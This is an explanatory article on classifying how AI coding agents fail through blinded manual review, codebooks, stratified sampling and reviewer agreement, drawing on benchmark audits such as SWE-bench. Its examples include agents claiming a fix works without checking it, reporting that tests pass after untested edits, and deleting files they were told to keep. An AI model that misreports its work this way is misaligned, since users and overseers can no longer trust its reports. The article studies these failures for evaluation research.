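# Blinded manual review and codebooks for classifying the failures of AI coding agents

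## What counts as a coding agent's failure and why people read the runs

Blinded manual review is a method for finding out how AI coding agents fail. A coding agent is an AI system that reads, edits and runs software to complete a programming task, such as repairing a bug. Developers mostly score these agents with automated tests, which show that an attempt failed but not how. Reviewers therefore read a sample of the attempts and sort the failures into categories. They follow a codebook, a set of written rules that defines each category and gives examples of what does and does not belong in it. The reviewers are not told which AI model produced each attempt, so its reputation cannot bias their judgement. A second reviewer independently classifies part of the sample, and the team reports how often the two agreed.

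Social scientists have long sorted interviews and documents this way, and they call such a category a "code". That word would be confusing in a report about programs, so this one uses *label* instead. The person who assigns the label is a *reviewer*.

### One run, from task to test result

Django, a Python framework for building websites, once accepted usernames that ended in an invisible line break. It checked usernames against a pattern of permitted characters, which ended in a symbol that also matches just before a final line break. The pattern appeared in two places, once for plain English letters and once for the wider Unicode alphabet. The bug report later became a task in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that AI companies have used to compare their models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reprints the human-written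 fix, which replaces the symbol in both places.

The following attempt at this real task is imagined. An agent receives the bug report and a copy of the code from before the repair. It tries to open a file that does not exist, gets an error message, searches the project and finds the right file. It corrects the first pattern but overlooks the second, ten lines further down. It runs the project's own tests, which stop at once because a setting is missing, and does not try again. In its closing message, it states that usernames with a trailing line break are now rejected. The benchmark's software then applies the agent's changes and runs tests the agent has never seen. One test submits a Unicode username with a trailing line break and fails because the program accepts the name.

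A *run* is one attempt by an agent at a task. A reviewer can read the task text, the trajectory, the patch and the test output. The *trajectory* is the step-by-step record of what the agent did, including each command and the computer's reply. The *patch* is the final change to the code. The test output shows which tests failed and the error messages. In SWE-bench, some tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct repair, while others check that the repair hasn't broken anything else. A run passes only if every test passes.

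Several things went wrong in the imagined run, and it helps to keep them apart.

| Term | Meaning | In the imagined run |
|---|---|---|
| Failed test | A check that gives the wrong result once the patch is in place | The test with the Unicode username |
| Symptom | The misbehaviour that an observer can see | The program accepts a name that it should refuse |
| Error | Any wrong step in the trajectory, even one that the agent later repairs | The wrong file path, the overlooked pattern, the abandoned tests |
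| Decisive error | The error that determines the run's failure, which need not be the first | The overlooked pattern or the abandoned tests |
| Failure mode | A named and defined way of going wrong that many runs can share | "Incomplete change" or "unverified completion" |

The first error, the wrong file path, did no harm, but reviewers could disagree about which of the later errors was decisive. One reviewer would choose the overlooked pattern because it is the only reason the patch is wrong. Another would choose the agent's claim of success, because the agent had no evidence for it and could have exposed the gap in seconds by trying one bad username on both patterns. This second reviewer would label the run *unverified completion*, meaning that the agent declares the task done without running a check that exercises its change. Careful reviewers can disagree in this way, so the codebook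 needs to give them a rule for choosing the decisive error.

Software engineers have an older version of these distinctions. Kamkar's (2006) lecture slides on testing describe how a human error can lead to a fault in the program, which can then lead to a failure. A human programmer's error usually leaves no trace except the faulty code, but an agent's trajectory preserves many of the steps between error and failure. People read trajectories mainly to find those steps, because the same failed test could have followed from an edit to the wrong file, a misreading of the bug report or a time limit, and each calls for a different remedy.

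### When the test is at fault

An agent can also fail a test because the test itself is wrong. SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its problems from resolved issues in 12 open-source Python projects and its tests from the code changes that resolved them. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* lists the weaknesses that the company wanted to remove: tests so specific that correct solutions fail them, vague task descriptions, and software environments in which tests fail whatever the agent has done. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems, with three assigned to each, and OpenAI published the 500 that remained as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024.

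By February 2026, the best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark. It selected 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 independent runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team re-checked every issue they flagged. The reviewers found material faults in the tests, the task description or both in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

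The largest group, 35.5% of the audited problems, had tests that were too narrow because they enforced details of one solution. In a task from pylint, a tool for checking Python code, the agent has to make a diagram generator read type annotations. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the task text never mentions. An agent that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails before the tests check what its code does.

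Another 18.8% had tests that covered behaviour the task never asked for. OpenAI's example comes from the mathematics library SymPy, where one human code change resolved three separate issues with a function. The task text describes only one of these issues, but the tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described issue and then failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had faults that fitted neither group.

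The SymPy task also shows why agreement between reviewers is not enough. Two reviewers who trusted the tests would both label such a run as an incomplete repair. Their labels would be *reliable*, since the reviewers agree, but wrong and therefore not *valid*. Reviewers therefore have to compare the test with the task text before blaming the agent, and the codebook needs a label for runs in which the task is at fault.

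OpenAI audited problems that gave o3 trouble, and faulty tests are one cause of trouble, so the 59.4% does not represent the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, which is a minimum because the audit left out the other 362. Tests that reject correct work are probably rarer among those 362, since o3 could pass them consistently, but a model can sometimes pass an unfair test. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task text did not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from Django's release history. The 59.4% is also a share of problems, not of failed runs, and an agent can make a real error on a problem whose tests are also faulty.

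OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter screened all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. Five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and they identified 249 as broken, or 34.1% of the public set. OpenAI put its overall estimate at about 30% and withdrew the recommendation. Because the screening covered every task, this figure describes the whole benchmark, apart from any faults the filter missed. Some of the faults are tiny. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions called for a single space while the hidden test expected two.

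The second audit also found the opposite problem, tests that checked too little and could pass an incomplete repair. For 9.4% of the benchmark, this was the fault the engineers chose most often. A reviewer who opens only failed runs will never see these cases. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has asked software maintainers to judge patches that had passed their tests. Choosing a label for a fault often means deciding where the blame lies. Between the audits, OpenAI renamed "wide tests" to "underspecified prompts", which describes the same mismatch but as a fault in the task text instead of the test.

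### Sorting defects before there were agents

Software engineers were classifying defects by hand decades before coding agents existed. The best-known scheme, *Orthogonal Defect Classification* (Chillarege, Bhandari and colleagues, 1992), came from IBM. It gives each defect one of eight types according to what the programmer changed to fix it. An "assignment" defect needs a few lines of code, such as a corrected starting value, while a "function" defect needs a formal design change. The other types cover interfaces, checks on data, timing, packaging, documentation and algorithms. The list was kept short because people can tell a few distinct classes apart more accurately than many.

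The counts were meant to guide decisions. Chillarege and colleagues applied the scheme in hindsight to a troubled IBM component and found that function defects had grown to almost half of the total by the last period of testing, which suggested reviewing the design again rather than running more tests. A developer can use counts of an agent's failure modes in the same way, but has less evidence for classifying each failure. The IBM scheme relied on a repair that the programmer had just finished, and its inventors distrusted questions such as where in the process a defect had arisen, because the answers were opinions. A failed run may have a human reference solution, but nobody has repaired the agent's own patch, so a reviewer looking for the decisive error has to answer a question much like the ones the inventors distrusted.

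Counts of this kind are of little use if two people would sort the same defects differently. El Emam and Wieczorek (1998), in *The Repeatability of Code Defect Classifications*, knew of no systematic check of this agreement and ran one on records from a German software project. Inspectors worked in pairs, and each read the code and classified its defects alone before the two met. El Emam and Wieczorek measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects the share of matching labels for matches expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. One pair reached 0.66 on 99 defects and the other 0.82 on 41. The first pair's figure rose to 0.73 when the analysts merged two classes, "data" and "assignment", that developers also found hard to separate. These results cover only the defects that both inspectors in a pair found, fewer than a quarter of the 605 on record.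 However, kappa almost never fell below 0.6 in a simulation of the missing labels.

Freimut, Denger and Ketterer (2005), in *An Industrial Case Study of Implementing and Validating Defect Classification*, found a similar level of agreement at the engineering company Bosch. The kappa was 0.65 between the labels developers gave 68 defects while fixing them and those given by the person responsible for the classification scheme.

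Agreement was generally weaker among people who, unlike those reviewers, did not know the software. Falessi and Cantone's *Exploring Feasibility of Software Defects Orthogonal Classification* describes a 2004 study by Henningsson and Wohlin in which eight graduates with little experience of the task classified thirty defects from a repository. The results suggested that their judgements were subjective. In Falessi and Cantone's own experiment, 112 students trained for six hours and then classified 24 short pieces of code, each with one planted defect. On average, the most popular category for a defect drew 69% of the labels, ranging from 48% for algorithm defects to 83% for missing or incorrect checks. The experimenters had an intended category for every defect but scored the students against the most popular answer, so the 69% measures reliability, not validity.

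The blog post *Classification of code updates* (2026) also reports low agreement. It reanalyses the work of five people who sorted two collections of defect reports by 13 kinds of impact. A version of kappa for several reviewers was between 0.26 and 0.29 for the collection of 962 reports and between 0.28 and 0.33 for the collection of 675. The reviewers were probably outsiders who had only the text of each report.

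Longer instructions don't always improve agreement between reviewers. In *Using the ISO/IEC 9126 product quality model to classify defects*, Vetro', Zazworka and colleagues (2012) had six people sort 78 defects by the aspect of software quality that each one harmed. Agreement between pairs of reviewers, measured with a version of kappa that gives credit for partly matching answers, ranged from 0.21 to 0.61 with six broad classes and was lower with 22 finer ones. Agreement fell after the reviewers received extended guidelines, though the drop was clear only for the finer classes. All six called the guidelines not very useful and said they would rather have had fuller defect reports. Vetro' and colleagues also warned that a scheme can achieve high agreement by having too few classes to cover what matters.

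The studies differ in their schemes, reviewers and material, so the spread in agreement from below 0.3 to above 0.8 has no single explanation. Reviewers of agent runs fall between the two groups. They learn far more from a trajectory than they would from a defect report, but they usually don't know the code. A team has to measure its own agreement rather than rely on a figure from any of these studies.

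### The steps of a review

A team first samples runs separately for each agent and outcome, so that its conclusions apply to all the runs and not just the ones somebody happened to open. It reads some of them without fixed categories and notes what went wrong, which is also how MAST, a taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems, began. From the notes it writes a codebook, tries it on further runs, and revises the rules that reviewers apply differently. It then *freezes* the codebook, so the wording no longer changes once labelling for the final results begins. Somebody who will not label any runs removes the model's name and, where possible, the test result. One reviewer labels the whole sample, and a second labels part of it without seeing the first reviewer's choices. The team calculates their agreement from these original labels before the reviewers settle their differences. If there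 are too many runs for people to read, a language model can label the rest once the team has compared its labels with the reviewers'. Finally, the team estimates how common each failure mode is among all the runs and publishes the estimates with their uncertainty, the agreement figures and the codebook.

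## Drawing a stratified sample of runs

A benchmark can produce thousands of runs, and each takes time to read. *Failure as a Process* (2026) covers 1,794 runs, with more than 63,000 steps in total, and labels all 1,184 failed runs instead of a sample. Labelling them by hand alone would have been impractical, so a language model drafted the labels and two people checked each one against the full trajectory. Reviewers working without drafted labels can usually read only a few hundred runs. Those runs can represent the rest if the team knows how likely each run was to be sampled.

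### Which runs are eligible

The team first lists the runs it wants to draw conclusions about. It specifies which agents, versions, tasks and dates to include, then decides how to handle runs that ended abnormally.

A team leaves out runs that contain no work by the agent, such as those stopped by a login error, because they have no agent mistake to classify. *TerminalWorld* (2026), a benchmark of command-line tasks, counts a run as an error if the testing software fails before the agent can begin, for instance because the isolated environment takes too long to start. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) removed infrastructure failures, roughly 27% of the runs, before analysing results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, another command-line benchmark.

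The sample should include runs that hit the time limit. They made up more than half of the failed runs that Buchanan and colleagues analysed. The weakest agents ran out of time more often than they submitted a wrong answer, so excluding these runs would hide the most common way those agents fail. Terminal-Bench tests whatever the agent has left behind when time runs out, and 11.8% of timed-out runs passed. The team should therefore take the outcome from the tests and record the timeout separately.

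Crashes in the middle of a run are harder to classify because the agent may have caused them. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) separates outside faults, such as an outage at the model's provider, from faults caused by the agent's own actions. For example, an agent may fill the disk with logs and then be unable to save its later work.

Memory limits can make it hard to separate infrastructure failures from agent failures. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), engineers ran one model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. Infrastructure errors stopped 5.8% of runs when the system killed any run that exceeded the task's stated allowance, and 0.5% when there was no cap. Tripling the allowance cut the errors to 2.1% without a clear change in the pass rate, because most of the runs that crashed under the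 strict limit would have failed anyway. In one statistics task, some models ran out of memory installing a large collection of data-science packages before they had written any of the solution. Other models wrote the mathematics themselves and stayed within the limit. A team that excluded every out-of-memory crash would miss this real difference between the models. It is safer to exclude a crash only when the log contains evidence of a cause outside the agent's control.

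Excluding runs leaves gaps in the sample, and some agents may lose more runs than others. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) fills these gaps by rerunning the same task with the same agent whenever the test setup determined the outcome, and lists the number of reruns for each agent. If a rerun isn't possible, the team can at least report the share of planned runs that received a score. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) gives a score for 2,062 of 2,073 planned runs in its additional experiments, or 99.47%.

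### Successful runs and the unit of counting

A team needs to sample successful runs as well as failures to find out whether a behaviour sets failures apart. It can sample failures alone if it only wants to know how common each failure mode is among them. In *CUA-SWE*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on repairs to websites, games, mobile apps and server software. In the "hybrid" condition, the agents could also look at the running program and operate it with mouse and keyboard. Reviewers found gaps in the agent's checking in 82 of 84 sampled hybrid failures, but also in 36 of 41 sampled successes, so the gaps alone don't explain the failures. Reviewing successful runs can also reveal incomplete patches that weak tests let through.

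In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools. To their main sample they added 620 successful runs, each paired with a run by the same model on the same task but with a different harness, so that a reader could see where the two attempts diverged. They left the added runs out of their percentages because they had selected them to make these pairs.

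The team also has to decide what counts as one item. On a benchmark, this is normally the run, which some papers call an episode. A developer's working session may contain many requests, so it makes sense to treat everything from each request through the agent's answer as a separate episode. Otherwise a session with one bad answer out of ten would count as a single failure.

Researchers who study agents in public projects often count pull requests, which are proposals to merge a code change. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) draws on 353 rejected and 364 merged pull requests, while *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani et al., 2026) samples 600 rejected ones. A rejection is weaker evidence than a failed test because maintainers turn down changes for many reasons. Reviewers in the first study needed one category for rejections that were not the agent's fault and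 another for those with no visible reason. One pull request may also come from several runs, so the share of pull requests with a given failure may differ from the share of runs with it.

### Choosing the strata

A *stratum* is a group of runs that the team samples separately. The course notes *Stratified Sampling* state that the strata must not overlap, that together they must cover the whole population, and that every item must have a known chance of selection. If the team fills each stratum with whatever runs are at hand, it has a quota sample, and weighting cannot be relied on to make that sample representative.

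Researchers almost always stratify by agent, because they want to compare agents and a purely random draw could contain very few runs from one of them. They also stratify by outcome if the sample includes successes. Stratifying by task type is useful when different kinds of tasks are likely to fail in different ways.

Run length is worth stratifying by because long trajectories are tedious, and reviewers left to choose would probably avoid them. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reports 47 failed runs in three groups: 17 shorter runs with a submitted patch, 12 longer runs with a submitted patch, and 18 runs that reached the step limit. All 47 came from tasks that the agent passed between a quarter and three quarters of the time, so the results don't cover tasks that it always fails, however well the sample represents different run lengths.

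A team can stratify only by facts it has before anyone reads the runs, so it cannot stratify by failure mode. One or two variables are usually enough, and each added variable multiplies the number of strata. Three agents, four task types, two outcomes and three lengths make 72 strata, which leaves about four runs in each if the team can read 300. The lecture *Stratified Sampling: Allocation Methods* sets a minimum of two per stratum, since a single item can't show how much its stratum varies. The team can record other variables for later description.

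### How many runs to take from each stratum

This example is invented, and its numbers are used again in later sections. On the same benchmark, agent A has 1,200 failed runs, agent B has 600 and agent C has 200. The team wants to know how often these runs end in unverified completion, where the agent claims success without checking, as in the Django example. The team has time to read 300 of the 2,000 runs and treats each agent as a stratum.

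Proportional allocation gives each agent the same share of the sample as it has of the population, here 180, 90 and 30 runs. Every run has the same chance of selection, so the percentage in the sample directly estimates the percentage in the population. This is the right choice when the main result is one figure for all runs. It works poorly for agent C, because 30 runs give little information about C's own failures.

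Equal allocation takes 100 runs from each agent. It suits a team that wants to compare agents or describe each one's failure modes. But it heavily over-represents agent C's runs, so the team must correct for that in any overall figure.

Variance-based allocation assigns more reviews to the strata where they reduce uncertainty most. The usual version is Neyman allocation. SAS's software manual *The SURVEYSELECT Procedure* gives stratum *h*'s share of the sample as N_h × S_h divided by the sum of N × S over all strata, where N_h is the number of runs in the stratum and S_h is the standard deviation of the measured value among those runs. For a label that is either present or absent, S_h is the square root of p(1 − p), where p is the share of runs in the stratum that have the label. S_h is largest when half of the runs have the label and small when almost all or almost none do. If runs in some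 strata take longer to read, the more general optimal allocation also divides each N_h × S_h by the square root of the stratum's reading time per run.

As Zuev (2013) explains in *Neyman Allocation vs Proportional Allocation*, this choice gives the smallest variance for a fixed sample size. But the team has to know S_h before reading the runs. Each failure mode also has its own S_h, so the best allocation for one mode is not the best for another. The method fits a team that cares mainly about one mode and has estimates of S_h from an earlier review or a pilot. *Optimizing a mixed allocation* proves that the result changes little near the best compromise between the proportional and Neyman allocations, so rough estimates may be good enough.

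The team in the example wants to compare the agents and takes 100 runs from each.

### Weighting the invented sample

Reviewers find unverified completion in 20 of agent A's runs, 35 of B's and 50 of C's. The *weight* of a sampled run is the number of runs in the population that it represents, which is the size of its stratum divided by the number of runs sampled from it.

| Agent (invented) | Failed runs | Sampled | Weight | Unverified completion in the sample | Estimate for all failed runs |
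|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,200 | 100 | 12 | 20 | 240 |
| B | 600 | 100 | 6 | 35 | 210 |
| C | 200 | 100 | 2 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 2,000 | 300 | | 105 | 550 |

Without weights, the share is 105 out of 300, or 35%. With weights, it is 550 out of 2,000, or 27.5%. The unweighted figure is too high because agent C, which has the largest share of unverified completions, supplies a third of the sample but only a tenth of the failed runs. Multiplying each agent's percentage by its share of the failed runs and adding the results also gives 27.5% (0.6 × 20% + 0.3 × 35% + 0.1 × 50%).

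The estimated totals also help prevent readers from mistaking a failure type's share of an agent's failures for how often it occurs across all the agent's attempts. Unverified completions make up half of agent C's failures and a fifth of agent A's, but A has more than twice as many of them because it has six times as many failed runs.

The standard error shows how far the 27.5% would typically move if the team drew another sample in the same way. Each agent contributes the square of its population share times p(1 − p)/n, where n is the number of its runs in the sample:

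- Agent A: 0.6² × 0.20 × 0.80 / 100 = 0.000576
- Agent B: 0.3² × 0.35 × 0.65 / 100 = 0.000205
- Agent C: 0.1² × 0.50 × 0.50 / 100 = 0.000025

The sum is 0.000806, and its square root, the standard error, is 0.028, or about 2.8 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from roughly 22% to 33%. This interval accounts only for sampling error, so mistakes in the labels need a separate correction.

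This calculation omits the finite-population correction, which accounts for how much of each stratum the team has read. Reviewers have seen half of agent C's failed runs, so only the other half remains uncertain. Multiplying each line by the unread fraction (11/12 for A, 5/6 for B and 1/2 for C) lowers the standard error to 2.7 points. The correction is appropriate if the team cares only about these 2,000 runs. Usually, though, the team wants to know how the agents behave in general. It is then better to leave the correction out, because the 2,000 runs are themselves a sample, and another attempt at the same task can end differently. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that a score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on which run they picked.

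Once the team has the results, it can calculate what the other allocations would have achieved if the agents' true shares were 20%, 35% and 50%.

| Allocation (invented example) | Runs from A, B and C | Standard error of the overall share | Standard error of the difference between A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 180, 90, 30 | 2.5 points | 9.6 points |
| Equal | 100, 100, 100 | 2.8 points | 6.4 points |
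| Neyman | 166, 99, 35 | 2.5 points | 9.0 points |

Equal allocation makes the overall figure slightly less precise but the comparison between A and C much more precise. Neyman allocation hardly improves on proportional allocation here because the three standard deviations are close together, between 0.40 and 0.50. It would help more with a failure mode that is common in one agent and nearly absent in the others.

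### A real design with many small strata

CUA-SWE contains 105 tasks, and agents made 2,040 attempts at them in the evaluation. Wang and colleagues had 214 of these attempts annotated in detail. To choose them, they divided the attempts by model, by domain (web, games, mobile or server software) and by whether the agent could see and operate the running program. This gave 77 combinations, and they took up to two failures and one success from each. They got two failures from every combination, 154 in total, but a success from only 60.

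They ranked the task names by a fixed hash, a function that always turns the same name into the same scrambled number, and took the runs at the top of the ranking. This procedure prevents anyone from favouring convenient runs, and anyone with the list can repeat the selection. If the hash depends only on the task name, the same few tasks tend to come up for every model, which helps comparisons between models but reduces the number of different tasks that reviewers see. Adding the agent's name to the text before hashing would spread the selection across more tasks.

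Each sampled attempt has a weight of N_h/n_h, the number of attempts in its stratum divided by the number selected, as in the invented example. GPT-6-Astra, an OpenAI model, had 24 successes and 12 failures on web tasks in the hybrid condition. The one sampled success has a weight of 24, and the two sampled failures have a weight of 6 each. If reviewers found a behaviour in both failures but not in the success, its unweighted share would be two out of three, or 67%, and its weighted share would be 12 out of 36, or 33%. If they also found it in the success, the weighted share would be 100%.

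Because a single run can strongly affect the weighted figures, Wang and colleagues use them only as description and give no confidence intervals. Among hybrid attempts in which the agent edited the code, the weighted success rate on web tasks was 45.8% when the agent had checked the running program after its last substantial edit and 5.7% when it had not. For games, the rates were 16.6% and 12.8%. The web difference is large, but easier tasks or better models could explain part of it.

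Yao and colleagues read far more runs, using a language model for most of the labelling. For each of 70 combinations of model and harness, they selected 80 runs on general tasks: 20 with full marks and 60 without. They initially split the 60 places equally between runs that scored zero, above zero but below 0.80, and from 0.80 up to full marks. If a band had too few runs, they gave the spare places to whichever other band below full marks had the most runs left. Within each band, they took at least two runs of each task type where available, then shared out the remaining places in proportion.

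Because of this design, full-mark runs make up exactly a quarter of every combination's sample, although GLM-5.3's actual rate of full-mark runs varied by 13.5 percentage points between harnesses. Yao and colleagues kept each run's selection probability, so a reader could compute weights. Their published error counts are unweighted, and they warn against using them to judge how common each error is.

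### Rare failure modes

A failure mode that reviewers don't see in the sample will probably not make it into the codebook. If a mode occurs in a share *p* of runs, the probability that none of *n* randomly drawn runs contains it is (1 − p)^n, so the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a mode in 1% of runs, a random sample of 300 has a 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, chance of including it.

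The invented sample has 300 runs, but reviewers don't have that chance of catching every mode. If only agent B produces a certain failure, in 1% of its failed runs, then reviewers can find it only in B's 100 sampled runs, and the chance falls to 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. The formula slightly underestimates the chance for small populations. Agent C has only 200 failed runs, so a mode that occurs in 1% of them appears in two runs, and a sample of 100 includes at least one of those two 75% of the time. To reach 95%, reviewers would have to read 155 of C's 200 runs.

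A failure mode that appears in none of an agent's 100 sampled runs could still affect up to about 3% of that agent's failures, at 95% confidence. A team that worries about a particular rare failure, such as an agent deleting files it was told to keep, can search all the trajectories for the relevant commands. The runs it finds are useful as examples but don't belong in the weighted estimates, because the team chose them for what they contain. Yao and colleagues treated 56 extra runs the same way, having added them to cover missing tasks and strata.

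### Several runs of the same task

The calculations so far treat every run as a separate piece of evidence, but benchmarks often run each agent several times on the same task, and those runs resemble one another. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) attributes this resemblance to their shared goal, tools and environment. If a project's tests are difficult to start, an agent may skip them in all four of its attempts, producing four unverified completions with the same cause. Statisticians call such a group of related items a *cluster*.

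Sampling several runs of the same task can increase the variance. It grows by a factor of 1 + ρ(m − 1), where *m* is the average number of runs per task and ρ measures how alike runs of the same task are, from 0 for no resemblance to 1 for identical results. This formula comes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish, and *GYROval* (2026) applies it to tests of language models. If agent A's 100 sampled runs were four runs on each of 25 tasks and ρ were 0.5, the factor would be 2.5, and the 100 runs would carry about as much information as 40 independent ones. The standard error of A's 20% would rise from 4.0 to 6.3 points. Miller (2024) points out in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that each cluster counts as a single observation when ρ is 1.

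The team can reduce the problem by sampling at most one failed run for each combination of agent and task. The weights then have to change, because a run drawn from a task that an agent failed four times represents four times as many runs as one from a task that the agent failed once.

Sampling several runs of the same task does save time, because a reviewer who understands the task can read further runs of it quickly. In *CodeTracer* (2026), each reviewer received all the runs of a task, from 15 combinations of model and agent, and so came to know the task well and could compare the attempts side by side. A team that works this way can review more runs, but it should judge the precision of its estimates by the number of tasks, not the number of runs.

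Resampling by task, or the *cluster bootstrap*, accounts for this dependence in the interval. A computer draws tasks at random from those in the sample, possibly drawing the same one more than once, until it has as many as before. Each time it draws a task, it includes all that task's sampled runs, from every agent, with their labels and weights. It then recalculates the result. In the invented example, it recalculates each agent's share and combines the three using the fixed proportions 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. When an unusual task drops out, all its runs drop out together, so the results spread more widely than if the computer had drawn single runs.

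*Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) used 15 tasks with five runs of each. Intervals that treated the runs as independent were typically about 1.5 times narrower than those from resampling tasks. Multiple measurements from the same run can't be treated as independent either. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026), one analysis has 284 measurements from 72 runs, each on a different software issue, so the researchers resampled the 72 issues.

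Tasks can also form clusters. Several CUA-SWE tasks are variants of one application, so Wang and colleagues compared two ways of resampling. On web tasks, GPT-6-Astra's success rate was 14.8 percentage points higher than GPT-5.6-Sol's, averaged over three attempts. Resampling individual tasks gave an interval from 3.7 to 25.9 points, which suggests a real lead. When they resampled the nine families of related tasks instead, the interval was −1.3 to 33.3 points, so there may be no lead.

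Resampling can't make up for a small number of clusters. *GYROval* cites about 50 clusters as the usual minimum for standard errors that allow for clustering, which tend to be too small when there are fewer. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* has 15 tasks, so it calls its intervals approximate and limits its conclusions to those tasks. A team with so few tasks gains more from adding tasks than from reading more runs of the same ones.

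## Deriving failure categories from the first reading

Once a team has drawn its sample, it needs categories to sort the runs into. It can build them from its own runs, adopt a published taxonomy, or adapt one where it doesn't fit the runs. In all three cases, people have to read some runs before the final labelling.

In the invented example, the team reads 120 failed runs, 40 from each agent, to derive its failure categories. It takes these runs from the 1,700 failed runs outside its sample of 300, so that it doesn't count failure modes in the same runs it used to identify them.

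### From notes to categories

A reviewer reads each run from the task text to the test output and notes what went wrong in plain words, without a list to choose from. This is *open labelling* (social scientists say "open coding"). Each note gives the step it refers to, so that somebody else can check it. The note should describe what the agent did and leave the reasons for later, because people agree less about reasons. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two researchers labelled 100 problems from developers' sessions with coding agents. They chose the same labels for the form of the problem in 79% of cases, but for its cause in only 65%.

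A long run may contain a dozen errors, and counting them all would give long runs too much influence. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, advises recording the first error that materially reduced the agent's chance of success. To find it, the reviewer imagines one step had been correct, with everything before it unchanged, and asks whether the run could still have failed in the same way. By this test, the error to record in the Django run is the overlooked pattern, because the program would have rejected the bad username if the agent had corrected both patterns.

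This rule could almost eliminate unverified completion from the counts, because a missing check only matters when something is already wrong, and that earlier error nearly always takes precedence. Jarmak's definition of the decisive step would still include some of these cases, since it covers a missed chance to stop the error if catching it was that step's job. The codebook can determine which error counts only if the reviewer notes both during the first reading.

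Jarmak recommends reading about 100 runs that vary in task, outcome, length and model version, including apparent successes in which the agent skipped its checks. The method comes from two practitioners, Orosz and Husain. Jarmak acknowledges that no controlled study supports it and that the number 100 is a convention.

Here are eight of the notes from the invented reading, each from a different run.

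| Note (invented) | Step | What the reviewer wrote | Category after grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | The test command stops because a setting is missing; the agent then announces that the bug is fixed | Unverified completion |
| 2 | 18 | Corrects the date format for imports; the export function has the same faulty line | Incomplete change |
| 3 | 44 | Runs the tests of a different module, which pass, and declares the task done | Unverified completion |
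| 4 | 9 | Edits a generated copy of the file, which the program never loads | Wrong location |
| 5 | 27 | Adds the option to the command line but not to the settings file; the task asks for both | Incomplete change |
| 6 | 52 | Rewrites the function after its last test, then reports that all tests pass | Unverified completion |
| 7 | 12 | Changes the function named in the error message; the bad value comes from its caller | Wrong location |
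| 8 | 35 | Fixes and tests the first example in the bug report but leaves the second one broken | Incomplete change |

The reviewer compares each new note with the earlier ones. Notes 1 and 3 begin as separate groups, "tests did not start" and "ran the wrong tests". Note 6 fits neither, because that agent ran the right tests too early. The reviewer merges all three because nobody checked the finished change in any of these runs. Notes 2, 4, 5 and 7 begin in one group, "edited the wrong code", but the edits in notes 2 and 5 were correct though incomplete, while those in notes 4 and 7 did nothing to fix the bug. The reviewer splits this group because an agent that stops too soon needs to search for other places that require the same change, while an agent in the wrong place needs to trace where the bad value comes from. Note 8 then joins notes 2 and 5.

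Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, wrote down rules for merging, splitting and keeping failure categories. They merged labels that described the same mechanism, split failures that looked alike if the cause, diagnostic sign or remedy differed, and kept a category only if it helped diagnosis in a way the existing ones did not. After every change, they went back to the records they had already labelled, since some might now belong in a different category.

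Even with such rules, two people can group the same material differently. In *Understanding Post-Quantum Cryptography Adoption* (2026), a study of problems software projects have with encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, two researchers independently labelled issue reports without a fixed list of labels. Their groupings scored 0.54 on the adjusted Rand index, where 1 means identical groupings and 0 is the score expected by chance. A taxonomy therefore partly reflects its makers' choices. If the team keeps the original notes, someone else can regroup them.

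### How MAST's 14 failure modes came about

MAST, an influential early taxonomy of agent failures, came from large-scale open labelling. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied systems in which several language-model agents divide up a task, for instance as programmer and tester. They deliberately chose five different systems and collected 150 runs on programming and mathematics problems. Six experts each spent more than 20 hours reading the runs, or about 48 minutes of expert time per run. The records averaged over 15,000 lines, so the experts cannot have read every line closely.

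The experts followed grounded theory, a method from sociology in which categories come from the material rather than a prior hypothesis. They labelled what they saw, compared it across systems, wrote memos, and continued until further runs showed no new kinds of failure. After later revision, there were 14 failure modes in three groups. Five modes concern the system's design, such as repeating steps or not recognising that the task is complete. Six concern how the agents interact, such as withholding information. The last three are ending too early, checking too little or not at all, and checking incorrectly. MAST separates some failures that the invented team merged. For example, note 3, which describes tests of the wrong module, could count as incorrect checking.

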